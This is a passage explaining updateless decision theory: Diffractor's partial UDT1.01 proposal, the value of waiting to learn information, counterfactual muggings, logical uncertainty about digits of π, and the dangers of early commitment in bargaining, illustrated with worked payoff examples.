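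No policy can cover all of these in advance. The agent could add its own estimates to the list of inputs, but it would then have to calculate how well each enlarged policy performs, and the results would be new unplanned observations. The same problem arises if the agent runs a logical inductor for a while and then fixes a policy, since nobody planned for what the inductor has concluded by then. Diffractor therefore asks for less than full updatelessness. In any plannable situation, the agent's later thinking should never leave it worse off than if it had committed in advance to a fixed action there.

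The proposal also reduces how much the agent must know. A complete description of the earlier ten-move problem needed about 2¹⁰³⁴ numbers. If the effect of each action on later observations doesn't depend on what the agent does elsewhere, about two million are enough. If past selves track only how much each later action changes their own expected utility, and not why, the figure drops to about two thousand. For example, someone can believe that keeping secrets tends to benefit them without working out when it does.

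Much of this remains a plan. Diffractor announced *UDT1.01* in March 2024 as a series of ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but only five had appeared by December 2025. One result is that, under assumptions Diffractor describes as worryingly strong, adding a little of the algorithm to any way of reacting helps at least as much as adding a little of any rival. One assumption is that the agent doesn't expect to do better by committing to an action now than its later self will expect from that action. This assumption fails against a weak opponent who can see a commitment but can't follow the agent's later reasoning, as in Agent Simulates Predictor. Diffractor also couldn't make the algorithm work with a logical inductor supplying its beliefs.

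### What an early self cannot know

Demski and Garrabrant note that updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation the agent might meet. A self that has hardly begun to think can't do this, and its policy can't use what it fails to foresee. Updateless choice looks unbeatable when someone else supplies the prior, since a policy can then always include "if you learn this, do that".

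Waiting has a value that early commitment gives up. Let x be what the agent will learn and f(x, y) the utility of doing y when x is true. If the agent's choice doesn't influence x, then

max_y E(f(x, y)) ≤ E(max_y f(x, y))

The left side is the highest payoff the agent can expect if it commits to one action now, and the right side is the payoff it expects if it chooses after learning x. If the agent wins $1 for correctly saying whether some digit of π is odd, guessing now earns 50 cents on average, while computing the digit first earns $1.

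Some information can help an agent even before a counterfactual mugging. Suppose the agent gains $2 if a bit is 1, provided that it would have paid $1 if the bit had been 0. An earlier clue matches the bit 75% of the time. An agent that ignores the clue and always pays earns 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average. If the clue is 1, the policy of paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25, and if it is 0, the policy is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25. An agent that reads the clue and adopts the policy of paying only when the clue is 1 averages 0.5 × $1.25 = $0.625.

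That advantage depends on what the predictor imagines. If she holds the clue fixed and asks only what the agent would have done with the other bit, the agent can safely read the clue. If she also imagines a different clue, the agent should choose its policy before reading it. So an agent ought to learn everything the predictor holds fixed and nothing she varies, which requires knowing how she thinks.

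An agent can also be unable to escape its early commitments. Suppose its prior gives significant probability to an environment that rewards only one exact policy. No experience can rule out this environment, because the agent can always suppose that it is in an imagined branch and that deviating would cause disaster at the start. Diffractor's partial answer is to compare the probability of the agent's situation with the influence that its choice there has on the start. When the probability is larger, the agent tends to act on its present concerns. If the effects of different choices simply add up, an agent expects to defer to its first self at most about once. Even then, it might keep deferring forever in histories that its first self thought very unlikely.

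Updatelessness about mathematics is harder to defend than updatelessness about coins. Suppose the predictor returns every week and always uses the *same* digit of π. An agent that keeps its original even odds pays $10 a week forever for the sake of a world in which arithmetic is different. It is also unclear how the predictor should imagine the digit being different. A logical inductor contains many traders that compute the digit in different ways, some of them hard to recognise, and the predictor has to decide which of those calculations to falsify. Two agents that always behave alike could then receive different rewards because of how they think, which makes the problem unfair.

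In one counterexample, the predictor doesn't have to simulate a mind with false beliefs about π. Before anyone can compute a certain digit of π, she estimates the probability p that the agent will pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd. Later, everyone can compute it. If it is even, she pays the agent $10 with probability p, and if it is odd, the agent may pay her $1. If she predicts well, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50 beforehand, and refusing is worth nothing. But an agent that has just worked out that the digit is odd would still rather keep its dollar. I think this is enough to show that the problem is real, though it doesn't settle where the agent should get its early beliefs.

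One compromise is for the agent to be updateless about observations while making full use of calculation. Defenders accept that such an agent will sometimes lose money, but expect it to recover some of the loss by binding itself in other ways when it sees the need. Critics reply that it would have to bind itself before thinking much, because thinking removes the motive to do so. Binding itself that early is dangerous in bargaining, because two agents that each resolve at the outset to accept no less than 60% of a shared sum, expecting the other to give way, will both leave with nothing. The agent also cannot safely think first about which information to ignore, because it will have used some of that information by the time it finishes.
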